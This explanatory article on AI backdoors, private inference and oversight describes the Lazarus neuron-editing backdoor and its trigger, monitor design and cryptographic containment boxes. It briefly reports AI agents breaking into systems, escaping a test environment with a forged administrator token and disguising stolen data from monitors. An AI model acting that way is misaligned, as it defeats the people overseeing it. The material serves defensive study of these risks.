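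Adding a backdoor to a language model doesn't require cryptography. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues), which Microsoft researchers published in November 2026, describes a method called Lazarus that adds one by editing fewer than ten neurons. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had discovered the central idea autonomously in February.

The edits are in the model's last feed-forward layer, which has more than 12,000 neurons in the smallest model tested. Each neuron multiplies its output weights by an activation

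a = silu(g · h) × (u · h),

where h is the model's internal state at that point in the text, and g and u are other weights of the neuron. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) acts as a gate. For z = −10 it gives about −0.0005, so the neuron does almost nothing, while for z = 10 it gives nearly 10.

The researchers chose dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. They set g so that the gate opens only when the trigger is present, and set the output weights so that the neuron makes one chosen token more likely. Several such neurons fire in sequence to make the model output a command. A few tokens are enough to download and run a script, which can do anything the agent has permission to do. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date, a project's name or a server's name in a tool's output.

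With seven edited neurons and 23 example sessions, the backdoored Nemotron-Terminal-8B issued the command in 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those that didn't. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. With six edited neurons and 23 examples, it issued the command in 51% of triggered sessions, and with 2,393 examples the rate rose to 83.7%. The edited Qwen model performed much like the original on two standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change.

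The edits are easier to find in the weights. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of edited test models without access to the originals, but it also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one in a thousand models on a download site had such a backdoor, scanning a thousand would produce about 98 alarms, nearly all false. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with its declared original where possible. Ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly, while this attack changes a few neurons a lot.

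The detector's success doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, because Lazarus doesn't use a hard mathematical problem to hide its edits. No key protects its trigger either, so anyone who learns the trigger can use it. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen attackers using the technique.

Signing would stop one version of this attack, in which a stranger edits a published model and uploads the result, because the developer's signature would no longer match. But many people run compressed or retrained versions made by others, which the original signature can't cover. And if an employee adds a backdoor to the weights before the company signs them, the signature will still be valid.

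### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

Suppose an outside evaluator spends a month testing the hospital's assistant and inspecting its weights. The provider then switches to a compressed version to save money, perhaps without considering it a different model. The evaluator's results may no longer hold, and Pogorelec notes that evaluators have had no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. If the evaluator publishes the model's hash or commitment alongside the results, the hospital can use a proof of identity to check that its answers come from the same weights. Constantin reports that regulators could similarly check whether a provider's chips are running approved models.

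The deployed system has to match the tested one in more than its weights. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack suggest that results for a model with its commercial safeguards are a poor guide to how the same weights behave without them. Song's system therefore commits the provider to its hidden instructions as well as its weights, but a hospital also needs to keep track of the tools and permissions it gives the assistant.

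A matching hash can't make up for a test that missed something. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that attacks when it sees the date 2027-01-01. It could pass every test in 2026, and its hash would still match when it attacked. But if someone later found the edited neurons, the hospital could use the hash in its records to identify which summaries that model had written and refuse to connect to any server still running it.

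## Does encryption also hide the model from the people who oversee it?

Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old transcripts, and METR worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by reading what the agents had written. Both investigations would have been impossible on a *private inference* service, which hides users' transcripts from the company's staff and deletes them after each answer. Such a service stops a curious employee from reading a patient's record, but it can also hide a user who is asking for malware or a model that is misbehaving.

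Encryption mainly hides the model from the AI company. A hospital that uses the model writes the prompt and receives the answer, so it can keep a copy of both. But someone chatting on a phone with a service that deletes everything may have no copy.

### What operators can still see

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request for servers that can prove they run publicly listed software, and the servers delete the data after answering. Apple's staff have no remote command line on these servers. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave them. Each server replaces its disk keys when it restarts and keeps no copy of the old ones, so any leftover data can't be read.

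The design also hides who sent each request. A relay run by another company removes the device's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. An attacker who has taken over one server therefore can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. For the same reason, Apple couldn't tell that ten suspicious requests came from one person, even if it could read them.

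Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system to Google's data centres in 2026, partly for agents that use tools. The rules on retention and staff access stay the same. For components that could leak user data, attestation now depends on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Apple (2026) also published Ernst & Young's audit of the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers for use, but an audit of that system does not show what the models do on those servers.

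WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages and suggests replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how the service handles logs. A confidential VM can export logs freely while it starts up, before it has the keys for talking to users. After that, a text log entry can leave only if it matches an approved pattern. The patterns are part of the attested software, so Meta can't quietly add new ones. Engineers can't log in, but they receive counters, such as processor load, and limited crash reports.

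Private Processing can also run classifiers inside the enclave to sort requests. Meta designed the system so that its staff can't infer a classifier's result even from the amount of traffic it causes. The service can refuse a request based on that result without anyone at Meta finding out.

Outside researchers can inspect the code, but Meta keeps the models and their hidden instructions private and publishes only hashes of them. A researcher can see that a model has changed but can't examine the new one.

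Web search lets data leave the enclave. The model writes a search query, which goes in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity and limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each, but 500 characters is enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. The white paper says prompt injection "does not expose any data to outside parties", yet it also gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of searches. The second statement is more realistic. Users can read every query afterwards and turn search off.

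Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, handles jobs such as summarising recordings on Pixel phones (Google, *Private AI Compute*). The Hacker News (2025) reports that it likewise allows no command-line access to the machines with Google's AI chips, and uses outside relays and anonymous tokens. A review by the security firm NCC Group found that timing differences in the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users obscures the signal. NCC Group (2025) also examined whether crashes could expose private data, but noted that its coverage of that question was limited.

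These promises depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws, all since repaired, that undermined the privacy of Meta's system before launch. The auditors warn that any input the attestation doesn't measure can become a vulnerability.

### A chatbot that keeps no evidence

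In May 2026 Meta used the same technology for a chatbot. Meta says in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) that nobody but the user, not even Meta, can read an Incognito Chat, and that the messages disappear by default.

Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that he thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private, but he saw a risk that nobody could hold the company to account for the answers. If a chat contributed to someone's death, neither the family nor Meta could retrieve it. OpenAI and Google have faced wrongful death lawsuits, according to the BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished.

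Meta relies on the chatbot to police itself. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the chatbot tries to steer the user towards help, then refuses, and can "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely", Good Morning America reported. Meta can't review real conversations to find out how well this works.

A further problem for businesses is that Meta's announcement doesn't describe audit logs or legal holds (which preserve records for a court case), as TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) points out. The article also cites the security firm Secorizon, which checked 40 sections of the public log that is supposed to let outsiders verify the system. Thirty were still at their first entry and ten had never been started. This casts doubt on how well outsiders could verify the system, though it doesn't show that Meta could read any chats.

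### The dispute over watching

AI companies argue that some misuse can't be recognised from a single request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Someone planning to attack a hospital might ask about its login system on Monday, request a network scanner on Tuesday and ask for changes to the scanner on Wednesday, but an honest administrator could have made any of those requests.

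Anthropic and OpenAI have responded differently. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic was requiring business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic has since said it will soften the rule. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers.

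Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects to companies monitoring users. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers. He wants companies to monitor the models instead, using narrow models that each look for one kind of bad behaviour. Marlinspike runs Confer, a private chatbot service, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

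His concern about abuse applies even if no one at the company is malicious. Apple gives the example of an administrator who backs up a failing server and accidentally copies users' data. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials because they give access to so much. A store of conversations kept for safety reviews would attract the same thieves, as well as governments with legal orders.

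Watching the model without also watching the user is harder than Marlinspike's proposal suggests. When the hospital's assistant summarises a record, its output is the patient's data. Whoever checks the output for misconduct reads about the patient, unless the check runs where no person can see it.

End-to-end encrypted messaging raises the same difficulty. In 2024 Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues favoured running AI features on users' own devices. Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also find on-device features less concerning. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), they question whether enclaves solve the problem for larger models. Meta says it aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption but acknowledges that its system needs different security guarantees. The difference matters because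 researchers have broken the protections of the AMD processors that Meta uses.

The safety case for keeping records readable is strongest for agents, which can do damage without a user asking for it. But readable records don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. OpenAI says that around 26 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

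### Ways to keep some oversight

| Arrangement | Who sees plaintext | What it misses | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor inside the enclave | The model and the monitor, but no person | Behaviour the monitor doesn't recognise, and patterns across sessions if the enclave keeps nothing | The monitor's developer, the chip makers and anyone with physical access |
| Check on the user's device | The user and the checking software | What happens on the server, and misuse by a user who turns the check off | The supplier of the checking software |
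| Aggregate statistics | Only software on the device or in an enclave | Single incidents | Whoever chooses the counts and the privacy settings, and the chip makers |
| Sealed log | Nobody, until enough key holders agree to open it | Little that it records, but it raises no alarm | The key holders, and the enclave that writes the log |

A monitor inside the enclave can stop a dangerous answer before it leaves, but its designers have to decide who learns of the result. If nobody does, as in Meta's design, a user can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. If the company gets an alert, it learns something about a conversation it promised not to read. A monitor can also fail because models can encrypt or disguise content, as OpenAI's agents did with a stolen archive. There are also theoretical limits on what a filter weaker than the model can detect.

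WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which Meta is testing, shows how a check on the user's device can work. A small model on the phone examines messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts and warns of likely scams. It reports nothing automatically, and the user can turn it off. Privacy advocates worry that a checker built for scams could later be used to look for political speech. In response, Meta publishes the model's weights and logs every version publicly, and the phone rejects any version that isn't in the log. That makes it hard to target one person secretly, but a government could still openly order a change for everyone.

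Scam Alert also produces aggregate statistics. Phones send counts of warnings to an enclave, which combines them, withholds results from groups that are too small and adds random noise. This is *differential privacy*: the noise is large enough that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the result. If each person can change a count by at most one, a common method uses noise with a standard deviation of

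√2 / ε,

where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.5 this is about 2.8. Noise of that size makes no practical difference to a total of 40,000 warnings, but it hides a single one. An operator can therefore learn that a model's behaviour is changing without being able to find a particular incident.

A sealed log keeps the full record but splits the key that opens it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. To require two of three parties, choose a random number a and compute

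f(x) = K + ax,

where K is the key and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. The hospital gets f(1), the AI company f(2) and an outside auditor f(3). One share reveals nothing about K, but any two determine the line and therefore the key. For example,

K = 2f(1) − f(2).

The enclave encrypts each record as it writes it and can use a new key every day, so that decrypting Tuesday's log doesn't expose Wednesday's. Each record should also include a hash of the previous one, which would reveal whether the host had deleted an entry from the middle of the log.

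Companies have published similar ideas. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can store data under a key that the customer controls, but then one party decides alone. Anthropic is exploring key servers run by independent parties, though these would be used to approve enclave software. Sealing a log gives up some of the protection in Apple's and Meta's designs, where an attacker who breaks in today finds no old conversations. Sealing also fails if two key holders collude or a court can order both to cooperate.

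### What the hospital could do

Suppose the hospital's assistant sends 400 summaries a day, and on Tuesday one goes to the wrong address.

The hospital could catch some of these mistakes on its own computers by comparing each recipient with its directory before the email leaves. This wouldn't reduce privacy, because the hospital already has the plaintext. The check would block a stranger's address planted in a scanned letter, but not an email to the wrong one of two family doctors with the same surname, since both are in the directory.

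A monitor in the AI company's enclave reads the whole prompt, so it might detect the planted instruction. If it wrongly flagged 1% of requests, it would raise four false alarms a day, few enough for a clerk to check. The enclave should send these warnings to the hospital, not the AI company, because the hospital is entitled to read the record.

With the noise described above, the company couldn't detect one stray email from its daily counts. But if an assistant learned to send full records to whichever clinic replies fastest, and the number of full records sent rose from 2 a day to 60, the counts would probably show it. The company could also see whether the same thing was happening at other hospitals.

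If the patient complains three weeks later, the mail server's log won't show why the email went astray. The hospital and the auditor could open Tuesday's sealed records and look for the hidden line or the shared surname. The hospital could learn much of this from its own copies, but the sealed records might also include the model's written reasoning, and the hospital couldn't alter them to hide its own mistake.

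Contract terms affect the choice too. OpenAI lets customers with its healthcare agreement send patient data to eligible services under Private Safety Processing, even when the system retains the data. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. A hospital that has promised patients no outsider will read their records should check whether that promise allows for this exception.

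The hospital has good reason to combine all four arrangements for the assistant, because the assistant can send records to strangers. If the hospital also offered patients a chatbot for questions about HIV, with no tools or access to records, it could reasonably keep no log. Some harmful answers would then go undiscovered, but with a log, patients who feared a record of their questions might not ask them.

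## Could a model work on data it cannot read?

The hospital's assistant can leak a patient's record because the hospital gives it readable text. If the hospital keeps part of the record encrypted and withholds the key, the model can't disclose that part, whether it makes a mistake, follows a stranger's instructions or pursues an aim of its own. Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it. These methods hide the data from the computer's owner, but they restrain the model much less.

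### Codes in place of names

*Field-level encryption* uses separate keys for separate parts of a record. The hospital could encrypt names and addresses under one key and test results under another, then let the assistant's software decrypt only the test results. Where the name should be, the model would see a long string of random characters. If it copied one character wrongly, nobody could decrypt the string afterwards, so short codes called *placeholders* are more practical. The cardiologist's request would then work like this:

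1. A program on the hospital's computers replaces the patient's name with PATIENT_1 and the family doctor's with DOCTOR_1. It stores the real names in a table that the model's tools can't open.
2. The model writes a summary about PATIENT_1 and asks to send it to DOCTOR_1.
3. A separate program looks up the codes, restores the names and sends the email.

The AI company receives the patient's name only if the first program misses it, which could easily happen with a nickname in a scanned letter. Placeholders also help against prompt injection. If the sending program accepts only codes from its table, a hidden line in the letter can't add a stranger's address.

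However, if the sending program restores names in every message, the model can still send a named patient's summary to the wrong doctor. The hospital needs a rule about who may receive which names. It should also create new codes for each request. Otherwise, the AI company could collect years of information under one code, and a single slip that revealed the patient's name would identify all of it.

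The rest of the record may identify the patient anyway. Suppose a region has 400,000 people, and the record describes a 47-year-old woman with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If one person in 80 is 47 and half of them are women, the expected number of matches is

400,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/10,000 = 0.25,

so she is probably the only one. The hospital could replace her age with a range, but the right dose of a drug may depend on her exact age. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, count anonymisation among the methods that reduce a model's performance by altering its input. Placeholders work for facts that the model only has to pass along, such as an address, but not for facts it has to reason about.

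### Adding numbers without decrypting them

Arithmetic on an AES ciphertext gives gibberish, as Schneier notes in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*. With *homomorphic encryption*, arithmetic on the ciphertexts produces the corresponding result in the plaintext.

A toy version works with whole numbers. The hospital chooses a secret key p = 10,007. To encrypt a number m below 100, it picks two random numbers, a small e and a larger q, and computes

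c = m + 100e + pq.

To decrypt, it divides by p, takes the remainder and keeps the last two digits. It might encrypt 7 and 5 as

7 + 100 × 3 + 10,007 × 52 = 520,671

5 + 100 × 4 + 10,007 × 81 = 810,972.

A server without the key adds the ciphertexts and returns 1,331,643. The hospital divides this by 10,007, gets a remainder of 712 and takes the last two digits, 12.

An attacker could easily break a scheme with such small numbers, but it shows the main difficulty. The random part 100e is noise, and it grows with each operation. If the server multiplies the two ciphertexts, the hospital should get 35. But the noisy values, 307 and 405, multiply to 124,335, which is larger than the key. Dividing by the key leaves a remainder of 4,251, so the hospital reads 51. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and when the noise leaves no room for further multiplications, a computationally intensive step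 called *bootstrapping* reduces it.

Researchers usually run language models under a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. CKKS can add and multiply approximately but can't divide or compute exponentials directly, so engineers replace those functions with polynomials.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on encrypted input. The customer encrypts the input and keeps the key, while the server holds readable weights and returns an encrypted result. Processing 128 tokens, or about 100 words, took 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier design on the same hardware. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reduced the time for 128 tokens to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards.

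An H100 needs about five milliseconds to read 8 billion ordinary weights from its memory, so an unprotected pass should take around a hundredth of a second. That makes the encrypted pass on one H100 roughly 10,000 times slower. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure as the upper end for homomorphic encryption, and reports a measured slowdown of less than 10% for enclaves.

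At the speed that You and colleagues reached on one H100, a model would take about an hour to read a patient record of 5,000 tokens, even if the time grew only in proportion to the length. The model would then have to write the summary one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026) speeds up this stage by storing encrypted intermediate results, so that the server doesn't process the whole text again for each new token.

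### Splitting a number into shares

*Secure multiparty computation* divides the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose there are two servers and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. The hospital splits 7 into the random-looking shares 62 and 45, which add up to 107 and so wrap around to 7. It splits 5 into 18 and 87.

| | Server A | Server B | Both shares together |
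|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 62 | 45 | 107, which wraps to 7 |
| Second number | 18 | 87 | 105, which wraps to 5 |
| Sum | 80 | 32 | 112, which wraps to 12 |

Each server adds its own two shares without contacting the other. Server A would be equally likely to receive 62 whatever the secret number was, so no amount of computing power could extract the number from that share. The two servers could recover the number if they pooled their shares.

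Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the servers have to exchange messages. Fan and colleagues identify this communication as the main overhead in multiparty systems. *FuseFSS* (2026), which uses two servers with one GPU each, reports gigabytes of traffic for a 128-token input. Each exchange also adds delay. If a protocol needed 1,000 exchanges per token and each took 4 milliseconds, the wide-area delay that *FuseFSS* assumes, the servers would spend four seconds per token waiting.

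The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under multiparty computation. It used three parties and took about five minutes per token, so a 200-token summary would take almost 17 hours. Most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018.

A faster approach hides the data only during the large multiplications. A trusted computer adds a random mask r to the input x, and an untrusted server computes

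W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.

The trusted computer subtracts Wr, which it has computed separately, and performs the remaining steps on plaintext. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Qwen2.5-72B. The trusted computer spent 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks. Masked data goes back and forth many times for each token, so the method needs a fast connection, such as one inside a data centre.

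Huang and colleagues run the trusted part in an enclave and the multiplications on an ordinary GPU. With masks, existing attacks recovered an average of 1.34% of the tokens, compared with over 97.5% without them. The masks are built from a base that the cloud also knows, so a better attack might recover more. Merbaum and colleagues found that an earlier masking scheme with reusable parts could leak information about the input.

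| Method | What the researchers measured | Result | Communication during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (You and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B reading 128 tokens on one H100 | 94.5 seconds | None with the customer |
| Multiparty computation (PUMA) | A 7-billion-weight model writing one token | About 5 minutes | Constant, among three parties |
| Masks (Merbaum and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B writing one token, with masks prepared earlier | 19–27 milliseconds on the trusted side | Many short round trips |
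| Enclave (Chrapek and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B and 13B on Intel processors | Less than 10% overhead | None with the customer |

### Who can't see the data

Hayes (2012) describes homomorphic encryption as the tool for people who don't trust even the recipient of their message. For the hospital, the recipient is whoever owns the server. That owner sees only ciphertext, but

Decrypt(F(W, Encrypt(x))) ≈ F(W, x),

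where F is the model's computation and W its weights. Apart from small errors, the hospital decrypts the same answer that the model would have given on plaintext.

An assistant that learned to send full records to the fastest clinic would therefore make the same request under encryption, and the hospital's software would decrypt the request and carry it out. A stranger's hidden line would also affect the answer, because the line is part of x. A placeholder, however, removes the name from x, so the model can't reveal the name unless it works it out from the context.

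Homomorphic encryption can also make oversight harder. An enclave can run a monitor on plaintext and send out a warning, but under homomorphic encryption the monitor's result would also be encrypted, so only the hospital could read it. The encryption doesn't prove which model ran, either. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, so a dishonest provider could substitute a cheaper model.

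### Christiano's cryptographic box

The same mathematics could protect the outside world from a program. Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes this for an AI that is much more intelligent than people and possibly hostile. Christiano, who was then a cryptographer, hoped such an AI could still be made to design a "friendly" successor, one with goals that are safe for people. Disconnecting the AI from the internet might not be enough, because any computation affects the machine's heat and radio emissions, and a superintelligence might find a way to use them. His scheme has five steps:

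1. Encrypt the AI's program and the data it needs, and keep the private key away from the computer.
2. Run the AI using only the public key. It writes its proposed successor to an encrypted output.
3. Destroy the AI after a fixed time.
4. Run an automatic safety test on the proposal, still under encryption. Decrypt one bit, which says whether it passed.
5. If it passed, run the successor under encryption and decrypt only what it outputs. Otherwise decrypt nothing more.

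The argument for the box is that if the AI could affect the computer in any efficiently detectable way, an observer could distinguish it from a harmless program under the same encryption, which would mean the encryption was broken. One reader suggested that the AI might pause its calculations to send Morse code. A reply explained that a program can't pause under homomorphic encryption because the computer performs the same operations whatever the hidden values are; enclaves don't offer this protection.

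Performing the same operations every time is slow. If a program might read any one of 500 million memory locations, the computer has to process all of them. In the discussion, Christiano guessed that ordinary programs would run a couple of billion times slower, even on dedicated hardware. Neural networks are better suited to this because they perform largely the same multiplications for every input. But his scheme would probably slow them down by more than the 10,000-fold figure for Llama 3, because it encrypts the AI itself, whereas Fan and colleagues leave the weights readable.

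The most serious objection was that a hostile superintelligence would look for a design that passed the safety test without being safe. One commenter thought people would probably learn to build a safe AI themselves before they could verify one designed by a hostile superintelligence. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point, but argued that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The box would suit a mathematical problem, since a computer can check each step of a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI is safe.

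A person with the key might also decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano hoped for a restricted key that opens only approved answers, but didn't have a design for one. *Program obfuscation*, which hides how a program works while letting anyone run it, could in principle provide such a key. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* quotes Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, as saying that cautious versions have "expected runtimes [...] longer than the lifetime of the universe".

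A later comment in the thread, evidently by Christiano, says that the cryptography is fine but that he no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting. Others have continued to work on it. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 post, considers encrypting the whole process of training and testing a model, then decrypting the model only if it passes. It estimates the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and argues that AI companies wouldn't accept even a tenfold increase. It also warns that the key holders would gain dangerous power, because they would decide whether to release a superintelligence.

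The post's formula overestimates the computation required because it doubles the amount with every successive operation. The polynomials in Fan and colleagues' system require more than 1,000 successive multiplications, yet the calculation finishes in minutes because bootstrapping prevents that doubling. Even so, a 10,000-fold overhead would rule out training a large model this way.

*Planning to Build a Cryptographic Box with Perfect Secrecy* (2023) relied on a quantum encryption scheme that its author later found to be flawed. In July 2026 the same author published *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, which instead uses multiparty computation to split the AI among three computers. This method does not rely on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, but any two of the computers could reconstruct the AI by pooling their shares.

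The paper tests the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. It ran about three times slower than without protection, but all three sets of shares were on one machine, so that figure doesn't include network delay. The paper recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart so that stray signals don't carry shares between them. PUMA's five minutes per token is a better guide to how fast a language model would run.

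### Why agents need an opening

Christiano's box suits a task that people can describe in advance and whose answer a program can check, but an agent has to work with other systems during its task. The hospital's mail server, for example, can't deliver a message to an address it can't read, so something has to decrypt the assistant's request first.

Each decrypted request lets the model affect the world. Choosing one of eight doctors conveys three bits, and a 200-token summary can hide a 256-bit key. A program can check the doctor's address against a directory, but it can't reliably tell whether the summary leaves out an allergy or contains a hidden message.

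The hospital could move the record search inside the encryption, so the server wouldn't learn which patient the assistant had asked about. If the archive held 100,000 records, a straightforward search would have to process all of them to hide which one the assistant requested. The assistant would still need something outside the encryption to send the email.

A narrower task would limit the harm a model could do. The agent that pays suppliers could process encrypted invoices and return one bit for each, pay or hold. Ordinary software would take the amount and recipient from the hospital's own purchase orders. The agent could approve an invoice it should have held, but it couldn't invent a supplier. Nearly all of that protection comes from allowing only two answers, which the hospital could do without homomorphic encryption. The encryption would mainly add protection against an AI that tries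 to exploit the computer it runs on.

OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment through a package store they were supposed to use. If OpenAI had run the models under homomorphic encryption, it would still have had to decrypt their requests before the store could answer them, including the one with a forged administrator token.
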